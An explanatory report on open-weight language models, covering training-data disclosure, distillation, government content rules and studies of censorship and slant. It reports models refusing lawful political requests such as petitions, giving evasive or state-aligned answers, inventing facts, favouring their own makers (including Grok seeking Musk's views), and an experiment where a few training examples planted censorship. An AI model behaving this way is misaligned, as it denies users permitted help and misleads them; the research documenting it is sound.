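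A typical release includes the weights, code for running them, a licence and a technical report. The report usually covers the model's architecture and test scores at length, but the training data in only a paragraph or two. DeepSeek's report on V3 (2024), one of the fuller ones, gives the size of the pretraining data as 14.8 trillion tokens and outlines how the company processed it, but lists no sources. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) describes the data as trillions of tokens with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, filtered to remove hazardous biological and chemical material.

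| | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published | Published, with versions saved during training | Published, with versions saved during training |
| Pretraining text | Withheld, size given | Withheld, main subjects given | Published | Published, or code to rebuild it |
| Filtering rules | Outlined | Outlined | Published as code | Published as code |
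| Post-training examples | Withheld | Withheld | Published | Published |

Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, and Apertus from Swiss public universities. They are unusual.

Filtering rules determine which text is excluded from a model's training data. A developer might drop pages that contain words from a blocklist, or pages that another model scores as low in quality. If that second model gives polished prose higher scores, company press releases will stay in the data more often than complaints people post about the company. An outsider who knows only that the developer "filtered for quality" can't check whether this happened.

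Developers disclose even less about post-training. Raters follow written instructions when they choose between model outputs, and their choices become the preference data. Suppose the instructions ask for a neutral tone, and a rater sees two summaries of the same letter. One says the company "lobbied against" a clause and the other says it "provided technical input". A conscientious rater might well choose the second. After training on thousands of similar choices, the model would favor that kind of wording when describing lobbying, and a group reading its summaries couldn't look up where the wording came from. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, but the instructions to raters and the raters' choices mostly stay private.

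Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, labour, computing, models and effects. In the 2025 edition the average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM, which publishes weights, scored 95, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which also published weights, all scored below average. This suggests that publishing weights is a weak predictor of how much else a company discloses. The index measures only whether companies disclose their practices, so a company with a high score may still train on badly slanted data.

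### Why the weights don't reveal the sources

The missing list of sources cannot be read from the weights. During training, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts its parameters slightly to improve those predictions. The next batch changes many of the same parameters again. After millions of steps, each parameter is the sum of many small adjustments, and the file does not record which document caused which adjustment.

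DeepSeek-V3 is also too small to store all the text it was trained on. At roughly four bytes of text per token, its 14.8 trillion training tokens come to about 59 terabytes. Its 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, take up 0.67 terabytes, nearly 90 times less. Training therefore discards most of the text, and what remains is largely the patterns that many documents share.

Models memorise some passages, especially ones that appear many times in their training data. If a model can continue an obscure press release word for word, that press release or a copy was very probably in its training data. But a model that can't reproduce a document may still have been trained on it. Researchers can therefore sometimes use this method to show that a source was included, but can hardly ever use it to show that a source was left out or what share of the data it made up.

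### Governments that set rules for content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require adherence to core socialist values and forbid content that incites subversion or damages the national image. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the model, and the measures list further training as one way to correct it. A company may therefore retrain its model to comply in China and then publish the same weights worldwide, although it could instead rely on filters outside the model and leave the weights unchanged.

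A Chinese technical standard from 2024 illustrates what compliance involved. Developers had to sample each data source and reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the material was illegal or harmful, by a definition that included political content. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which covered subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. A model therefore could not pass by avoiding politics and had to give acceptable answers to the second set.

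The measures also entitle Chinese inspectors to ask a provider where its training data came from and what rules its labellers followed, which is much of what the citizens' group would like to know.

The American rules work through government purchasing. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that developers must not build in. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing information such as their standing instructions to the model. The order is far narrower than the Chinese measures. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, and a developer could make a separate version for federal customers. But most developers would rather train one model than two, and a large customer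 that names one particular ideology as bias gives them a commercial reason to steer their models away from it.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content that lists the main web domains they collected from. This list reveals much less than the data itself would, but the group could at least use it to check whether the company's own website was near the top.

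### What the House committees found

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that such use was widespread and hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Companies told the committees that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and the chairmen conceded that no American open-weight model matched that combination.

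IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three US companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 running each of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid the models' developers, so sales figures don't capture this kind of use. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

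The chairmen compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American networks bought cheaply and then spent billions of dollars removing. The comparison seems only partly right. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Beijing also can't switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server. The chairmen's case is stronger for future versions, since they report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

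They also argue that a company that adopts a model brings in the priorities and assumptions of whoever trained it. That is equally true of a model from Meta or Amazon. Those assumptions are unlikely to affect customer support at Airbnb much, but they could greatly affect a summary of a dispute over AI policy.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) outlines their 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work. The proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, would be more useful to the citizens' group. With such a list, Anysphere's customers would have known about Moonshot from the start.

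### Teachers that nobody names

Such a list would have to include any teacher model used in distillation, as well as the base model. Developers have a strong incentive not to disclose a teacher that belongs to a competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House science office made a similar accusation against foreign entities, mainly in China, in a memo that the House Homeland Security Committee cites. According to the chairmen's November report, federal investigations found the same methods.

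Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to check. RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated and notes that distillation usually breaches a company's terms of service but has not been established to infringe copyright. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's books without permission. That is a fair criticism of its standing to complain, but it has no bearing on whether the exchanges took place. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, replied that the number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek was too small to matter much.

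Whether 150,000 exchanges is a small number depends on the stage of training. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. But the model's post-training, which shapes how it answers, used only about 1.5 million examples, and the exchanges would equal a tenth of that set. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for censorship-safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, which, if true, would mean that an American company's model helped write a Chinese model's evasive answers.

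This is discouraging for someone trying to choose a model of independent origin. Suppose the citizens' group is investigating Anthropic and chooses Composer 2 because a different American company sells it. Composer 2 comes from a Moonshot model, and Moonshot, if the accusation is right, trained on millions of Claude's answers. The group would have had no reason to ask how much of Claude's outlook, if any, carried over to Composer 2.

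### Whether openness entrenches the largest firms

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that publishing weights does much to spread power. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they grant that open releases let people examine, reuse and extend a model. But they note that building one takes data, human labour, computing power, and the software frameworks in which developers write and train models. A few companies dominate most of these resources, and publishing weights doesn't transfer any of them.

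They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. When outsiders build on a firm's model or framework, the firm gets free improvements that fit its own systems, and it can hire people who already know its tools. One of their main examples is PyTorch, the framework that Meta created and later handed to a foundation. The release of Muse Spark Open two years later fit the pattern, since PyTorch's fine-tuning software supported the model from the start. They add that companies use the word "open" to win lighter regulation, and the industry letter of July 2026 is consistent with that claim.

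Some months earlier, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had argued the opposite in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wrote that people who can modify a model share in deciding what it may say, which a handful of developers would otherwise decide, and that open models can reduce concentration in the markets built on top of them. Some later evidence supports them. Hugging Face (2026) found that industry's share of model development on its platform fell from around 70 per cent before 2022 to about 37 per cent in 2025, and that individuals and loosely organised groups accounted for around half of downloads. DeepSeek and Moonshot now compete with companies many times their size, and Airbnb gets its models for free.

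Much of that community output, however, consists of modified versions of other people's models. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August report, gives Qwen 151,448 derivatives. It ranks a community account third as a source of derivatives, and that account publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds, many of which extend Qwen. Both sides can be right if one is talking about adapting and running models and the other about pretraining them. Open weights have let more people adapt and run models, and have brought a few new companies into pretraining. They haven't made it possible for a newsroom or a citizens' group to pretrain a model, and most of the undisclosed choices are made during pretraining.

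### Models with nothing withheld

Developers of fully open models disclose how they trained them, though the training is still expensive. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and published the pretraining text, the code that filtered it, the post-training examples and versions of the model saved during training. In September 2025, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, including material that dated from before the opt-out. They also published the charter of values that they used to shape its answers on contested subjects.

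Ai2's tool OLMoTrace (2025) shows one use of such a release. It searches the training data for long stretches of wording from an Olmo model's answer and displays the matching documents within seconds. If Olmo described the company's submissions as "constructive technical input", the citizens' group could see whether that phrase appeared in trade journals, in government reports or on the company's own site. Without the tool, the group could still count how many pages in the collection come from the company's site.

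A match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The same phrase might occur in thousands of other places, or the model might have produced it from general patterns it learned. The tool also misses paraphrases, so a view absorbed from many differently worded articles wouldn't show up as a match. To establish a cause, someone would have to retrain the model without those documents and compare the two versions. A full release makes that possible, but few groups could afford it for a model this size.

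The public documentation for Olmo 3, a fully open American model, also discloses which other models Ai2 used to create its training data. Ai2 built many of the preference pairs by taking the better answer from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a small Qwen model. Alibaba's models therefore partly shaped the kinds of answers Olmo 3 gives.

The fully open models are less capable. At release, the larger Olmo 3 came close to a Qwen model of the same size, and Apertus was roughly level with Meta's Llama 3 from the previous year. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as the larger Olmo 3 and 40 times as many as the larger Apertus. The fully open models are therefore better suited to the group's narrow tasks than to its long ones.

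These models also have funders. Swiss public institutions funded Apertus, and the telecommunications company Swisscom was a partner. Ai2, which develops Olmo, began with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In August 2025 it received $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia for open models. A group investigating Nvidia's lobbying would want to know about Nvidia's funding before choosing Olmo, and could then search Olmo's training data for Nvidia's name.

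## Do a developer's values and refusals stay in the downloaded weights?

A downloaded model lacks the provider's filters but keeps whatever the developer trained into the weights. The best evidence of how much was trained in comes from researchers who tested published weights directly rather than through a chat service. Their results suggest that some downloaded models refuse certain questions and repeat official positions, that closely related models can differ greatly in this, and that newer models often give a slanted answer where older ones refused.

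### Refusals that most models share

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), a study of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, distinguishes two kinds of restriction. "Global" censorship means refusals that nearly all large models share, such as declining to explain how to make explosives or break into a network. "Local" censorship is specific to one model and reflects its developer's policies or politics. It can be a biased or misleading answer as well as a refusal. A restriction counts as local only if other developers' models would answer the same question.

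A question about China can trigger either kind of refusal. The researchers found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83 per cent of an existing collection of 1,156 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of the questions asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. A Chinese model's refusals on that collection would therefore be weak evidence of political control.

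Shared refusals also stay in the downloaded weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testing body CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and sent the model 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building an attack but weren't worded in an openly malicious way. That may help explain why Hugging Face could use this model on its attack logs when hosted models refused.

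CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But the comparison is uneven because CAISI tested the American models with their services' filters on and GLM-5.2 from its weights alone.

### What stays in R1

To isolate local censorship, Naseh and colleagues started with 1,965 articles, archived by the news organisation China Digital Times, that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They used these to draw up 96 categories of sensitive subjects, then collected questions on them, mostly from Twitter and Reddit, with some written by GPT-4o. They dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful, asked R1 the rest, and kept those that R1 censored. That left about 10,030 questions in English.

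R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply. In 97.3 per cent of cases the reply was a template-like statement favourable to China, and in 2.7 per cent it was an explicit refusal. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. Software that detects refusals by searching for apologies and "I cannot" would count that reply as an answer.

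The researchers kept only questions that R1 censored, so the 10,030 questions can't show how often it censors in general. A separate test, with 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories, gives a better estimate. R1 censored every question in 66 categories, and its lowest rate was 67 per cent, on the Great Leap Forward. Because the categories came from deleted articles, these rates apply to subjects already known to be sensitive, not to Chinese politics as a whole.

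Naseh and colleagues describe their experiments as tests of released open-weight models, and they report that the censorship is part of the version of R1 distributed for local use, not only of DeepSeek's chatbot. They put the same 10,030 questions to several related models:

| Model | How the researchers reached it | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Released open-weight model | All, because the researchers selected the questions this way |
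| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | Weights run on the researchers' own choice of processors | 0.15 to 0.30 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure cloud service | 13.4 per cent |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Weights run locally | 13 clear refusals, or 0.13 per cent |

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so the two models share their pretraining. The large difference between them probably comes from post-training, although Azure could also have affected V3's answers. QwQ-32B was much stricter on Alibaba's website than when run locally, which fits the evidence that Chinese services add filters outside the weights.

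The distilled models are the most encouraging case for people who want R1's abilities without its politics. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, and almost none of R1's stock replies carried over. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) similarly reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

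But students can inherit censorship if even a few of their training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with some of R1's stock replies about Taiwan. With ten of these replies, the model censored 82 per cent of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, about 3 per cent of the training set, it censored 96 per cent (191 of 200). It also began to censor some questions on other sensitive subjects. Its mathematics and science scores hardly changed, so someone choosing a model by those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

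A model's ancestry alone is therefore a poor guide to its values and refusals. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. The R1 distillations suggest the opposite. Both results could hold if the outcome depends on the base model and the examples a developer adds, but developers often don't fully disclose either.

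The citizens' group mostly wants summaries from a model, and R1 did better at these. The researchers translated the deleted articles into English, then had R1 summarise and translate them, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no evidence of censorship in either task. R1 seems to give its stock replies only when asked a direct question. The result doesn't rule out a subtler change of emphasis, and the group would eventually want to ask direct questions too, such as who benefited from a clause.

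### Refusals, omissions and inventions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones. Their 145 questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation.

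In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than country of origin.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning that they missed the key facts. Some disputed the question, such as a reply that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Some avoided it, for example by describing internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall. Others included invented claims, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

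That last answer could be censorship, or the model's training text may simply have rarely mentioned Liu. The inaccuracy rates are consistent with both explanations. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. The Chinese and American models differ much more clearly in how often they refuse to answer.

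It is harder to establish why the Chinese models refuse more. The gap shrank considerably on the 30 least sensitive questions, but if weaker technology or different customers explained it, it should appear on harmless questions too. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only one of the four whose underlying version predated China's 2023 rules on AI-generated content. Pan and Xu take this as support for the view that companies restrict answers to comply with the state. They caution that their study is observational, covers models at particular moments, and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM is also a single model and could differ from the others in many ways.

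The study is weaker evidence about downloaded copies because some of the nine models, including GPT-4o, were available only as hosted services. Its comparison between countries therefore reflects both the models' weights and anything the services added.

### The same petition in two countries

Whole models are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoid this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request was about China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. This is the same idea as swapping one company's name for another's in the citizens' group's documents.

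The requests also varied in what the citizen wanted. Half asked for help organising others, for instance in a petition or a peaceful protest, and half asked for help writing something alone. Half supported a government policy and half opposed it. With 18 topics, that made 216 political requests, all lawful and non-violent.

| Explicit refusals in English, per cent | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
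|---|---|---|
| Request concerns China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| Request concerns a foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Request concerns an invented place | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Citizen wants to write alone | 32.6 | 0.5 |
| Citizen wants to organise others | 59.7 | 15.0 |

Naming China instead of a foreign country raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62.2 percentage points. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels for Chinese cities. General caution does not explain the difference, since the activity was identical.

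Organising others raised refusals by 27.1 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for opposing the government. The Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests even from people who wanted to demonstrate in support of the government. For harmless community events such as a charity book drive, the difference between organising and working alone was only about 8 points. This pattern resembles political scientists' findings that human censors in China often tolerate criticism but suppress whatever could bring people together.

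The models were less selective than those censors, however, and refused 42 per cent of requests to write something critical alone. They weren't confusing criticism with organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four labelled solitary political writing correctly 95 per cent of the time. (The fourth, Doubao, refused even to classify most requests about organising in China.)

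The models were more evasive in Chinese, where 23 per cent of their political answers were partial or heavily qualified, compared with about 2 per cent in English. Naming China raised the rate of explicit refusals by about 18 percentage points, and the combined rate of refusals and partial answers by about 32 points. An auditor who tested only in English, or counted only refusals, would misjudge how such a model treats Chinese-speaking users.

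The comparison between countries of origin was much weaker. Liu and colleagues used a different set of political requests, such as for help rigging an election or planning a coup, and matched them with equally severe non-political requests. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and the American models 64.7 per cent, a gap of 24.1 points. On the non-political requests the gap was 5.7 points (100 per cent against 94.3). The difference between the two gaps, 18.4 points, is how much of the Chinese models' higher refusal rate might be specific to politics.

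With only eight models, that difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them give a difference at least this large, so p = 0.243. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduces the estimate to −0.9 points. The lower American refusal rate also isn't obviously a virtue here. Gemini refused only 21 per cent of the political requests, and most people would probably prefer a model that refuses to help plan a coup.

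Liu and colleagues used the Chinese models through providers' interfaces and counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of service filters, and the 62-point effect is not an estimate of how a downloaded copy would behave. A gap also appeared in two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, which together refused 37 per cent of requests about China and 22 per cent of the others. This suggests that some of the effect, but probably not all of it, may come from the weights.

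### From refusal to reframing

A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, studied whether models instead give answers that advance the government's account. They tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, using the published versions rather than the developers' chat apps. Each model described 200 politically sensitive pictures and answered related questions in Chinese and English, for a total of 21,708 trials.

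A model might call the photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square "a military parade", or describe detention facilities in Xinjiang as vocational training centres. The researchers scored refusal and state-aligned framing separately to catch such answers. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, labelled every answer. The labels agreed with the majority of three human experts 89 per cent of the time on a sample of 200.

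Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing, and this held within every model, including the two non-Chinese ones. The Chinese models used this framing more than the others, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on the judge. Framing was most common, at 36.5 per cent, when the researchers showed no picture and asked the model to introduce a person or subject by name. With some iconic images, it persisted even when only a silhouette remained. The models therefore seem to respond to the subject they recognise rather than to details in the picture.

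Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, explicit refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose, so counting only refusals would suggest that Qwen was becoming more open. The models differ in size and, in one case, architecture, so the trend can't be attributed to a deliberate change of policy by Alibaba. All four are small, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, but a group that wanted to run Qwen on a laptop would be choosing from about this range.

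Tests of newer text models support the same conclusion. In October 2026, Ozerov asked models from several countries hundreds of questions about China for *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, published by the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but most of the recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Their answers did not always match those positions, though. When asked whether China violates human rights, the small GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and referred to extensive documentation by the United Nations and others.

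Ozerov also found that the lean depends on the setting. Chinese models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced the lean. The lean also typically fell when the model worked inside software for coding agents. The comparison includes closed, hosted models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. But it suggests that a single score can't describe how slanted a model is, so a group would have to test its copy in the language and for the task it had in mind.

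The American government's scores also vary by language. CAISI asks a model questions and measures what percentage of party talking points its answers align with, on average. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic. Two months earlier, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. The agency expanded its set of questions in between, so the two results are not directly comparable. CAISI also doesn't specify in its summaries of these tests whether it ran the weights itself, as it later did with GLM-5.2.

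CAISI has an interest in the outcome. The announcement about DeepSeek quotes the Commerce Secretary celebrating American dominance and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and academic studies using different questions found the same direction. But an opinion article in Just Security overstates the agency's findings, claiming that CAISI found the alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as an earlier DeepSeek model in Chinese and lower in English. CAISI's 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't include a censorship score.

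CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that some Chinese models, when asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in another country, stopped discussing that country and recited China's official positions. A filter that only blocks text could not produce such answers, so they probably come from the weights or from a provider's standing instructions. Chinese models may therefore be unreliable even for studying politics outside China, though readers can at least spot a switch to China more easily than a slightly slanted summary.

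### American and European models

Nearly all of these studies test models on subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, which American developers have little reason to restrict. A low score for an American model therefore means that it has no Chinese slant, but it could still have another. Ozerov defines a pro-China lean partly from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective", which is a reasonable way to measure distance from Beijing's positions but can't reveal a slant that Western models share.

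American models show some of the same patterns as Chinese ones on Chinese subjects. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 23 per cent of requests about China and almost none of the identical requests about other places. They also refused organisers more often than solitary writers. Both effects were smaller than in the Chinese models. American developers had no Chinese regulator to satisfy, so the cause must be something else, perhaps caution about users who could get into trouble, or material absorbed in training. Someone in Guangzhou may therefore get less help with a lawful petition from an American model than someone in Lyon would.

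A model can evidently pick up a slant that its developer didn't want. Most of the American models that Ozerov tested also became more favourable to China when questioned in Simplified Chinese, though they shifted much less than the Chinese models. In some routine tasks, OpenAI's latest image model inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2026), Maarten Buyl and colleagues looked for values without relying on a list of subjects forbidden in China. They asked popular models to describe many political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed how favourable each description was. The results varied with the model's region of origin and, for the same model, with the language used. American models also differed significantly from one another over progressive values, broadly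 in line with the reputations of the companies that made them.

The title claims somewhat more than this evidence supports. A model's descriptions may match its developer's outlook because of deliberate choices in post-training, or because of the raters the developer hired or the text it happened to collect. Several of the models were closed, so the researchers could use those only through services. For someone choosing a model, though, the cause matters less than the possibility that two American models will describe the same politician differently. The citizens' group shouldn't treat a model from Meta or Google as a neutral standard for judging Qwen.

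Measuring one model against others is still the most practical approach, since there is no agreed neutral answer to compare them with. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) propose a systematic way to do this in *Relative Bias*. Researchers put the same questions to a target model and several others, and an AI judge scores each answer for bias from 1 to 10. The target's deviation on each question is the absolute difference between its score and the average of the others' scores. If it scores 7 and the others average 3, it deviates by 4. Its overall result is the average deviation across all questions. A second version converts each answer into a list of numbers and uses these, rather than a judge, to measure how far apart the answers are in meaning.

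The method needs only the models' answers, so it works equally well on a downloaded copy and a hosted service. It can't detect a slant that every model shares, because no model then deviates from the others and the score stays low. The score also ignores the direction of a deviation, so an unusually frank model scores as high as an unusually biased one, and a person would still have to read the answers to tell them apart.

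### How models describe their own makers

The citizens' group is studying an AI company, so it would most like to know whether that company's model is biased in the company's favor. There is much less evidence about this than about China, and it comes mainly from hosted models.

For *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji ran about 20,000 queries on four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the interfaces for software developers, apparently because the models there often couldn't identify themselves. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, it favoured that competitor. The preference also affected practical tasks,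 such as evaluating job candidates and proposals for security software.

If that holds for open-weight models, a good part of the favouritism depends on a model being told who made it. Chat services usually include this information in their standing instructions, and someone who runs the weights can leave it out. But post-training can also teach a model who made it. One of the distilled models that Naseh and colleagues ran on processors they chose introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant developed by DeepSeek, before refusing a question that mentioned Tiananmen Square.

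Two incidents with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrate the difference. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's standing instructions included a line to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. Such instructions stay on the provider's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model would not include them. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a contested political question, although its visible instructions did not call for this. xAI said the model knew it was xAI's product and had looked for the company's or Musk's opinion to match it. Such behaviour might well remain in downloaded weights.

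The citizens' group could check this on its own material. Suppose it is investigating Meta and has downloaded Muse Spark Open. It could swap Meta's name for a competitor's and compare the summaries, then repeat the test after telling the model that Meta made it. A difference in the first test would point to something in the weights, but not necessarily a bias towards the model's developer, since the training data may have been more flattering about one company. If the gap widened in Meta's favour in the second test, the model would be favouring Meta because it had been told that Meta made it.

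## Can training data slant a model without the developer intending it?

Ozerov found that most of the American models he tested were more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Their developers have no obvious reason to want this, and the training text is a likely cause. A developer that collects much of the Chinese web also collects what the Chinese state publishes there, and a model can learn the official wording without anyone at the company intending it.

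### How common phrasing becomes a likely answer

Suppose 1,000 Chinese web pages describe the country's political system, 600 in official terms and 400 critically. A model trained to predict this text will give the official description a probability of about 60 per cent. If other sites reprint the official pages until there are 1,800 of them, the probability rises to about 82 per cent (1,800 of 2,200). If censors instead delete 300 of the critical pages, it rises to about 86 per cent (600 of 700) without anyone writing propaganda. Real models combine patterns from many contexts, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

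*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for the result of training on text that has survived state censorship. The term includes the effects of self-censorship, which leaves no deleted page to find.

Chinese and English text mostly consist of different tokens, so a model answering a question in Chinese draws more heavily on patterns from Chinese text. It can therefore describe the same government differently in the two languages. Post-training could remove this difference, but the developer would first have to notice it.

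### State wording in the training text

The fullest evidence comes from six studies of different kinds, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

| Study | What the researchers examined | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State wording in an open training corpus | Descriptive |
| 2 | Commercial models' recall of state phrases | Descriptive |
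| 3 | An open-weight model after further training | Experiment on training data |
| 4 | Their own questions, asked in two languages | Experiment on query language |
| 5 | Real users' questions, asked in two languages | Experiment on query language |
| 6 | Answers about 37 countries with different levels of press freedom | Correlational |

The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese articles. Most were newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web crawls, for pages that shared long stretches of wording with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million pages matched, or 1.64 per cent. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about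 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

The matching pages outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but that ratio compares wording copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1, which seems the fairer comparison and is still large.

Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked every official site would still collect most of this wording. Removing duplicate pages doesn't solve the problem either. CulturaX's developers had already done so, but these pages remained because most of them share only some passages with a state article.

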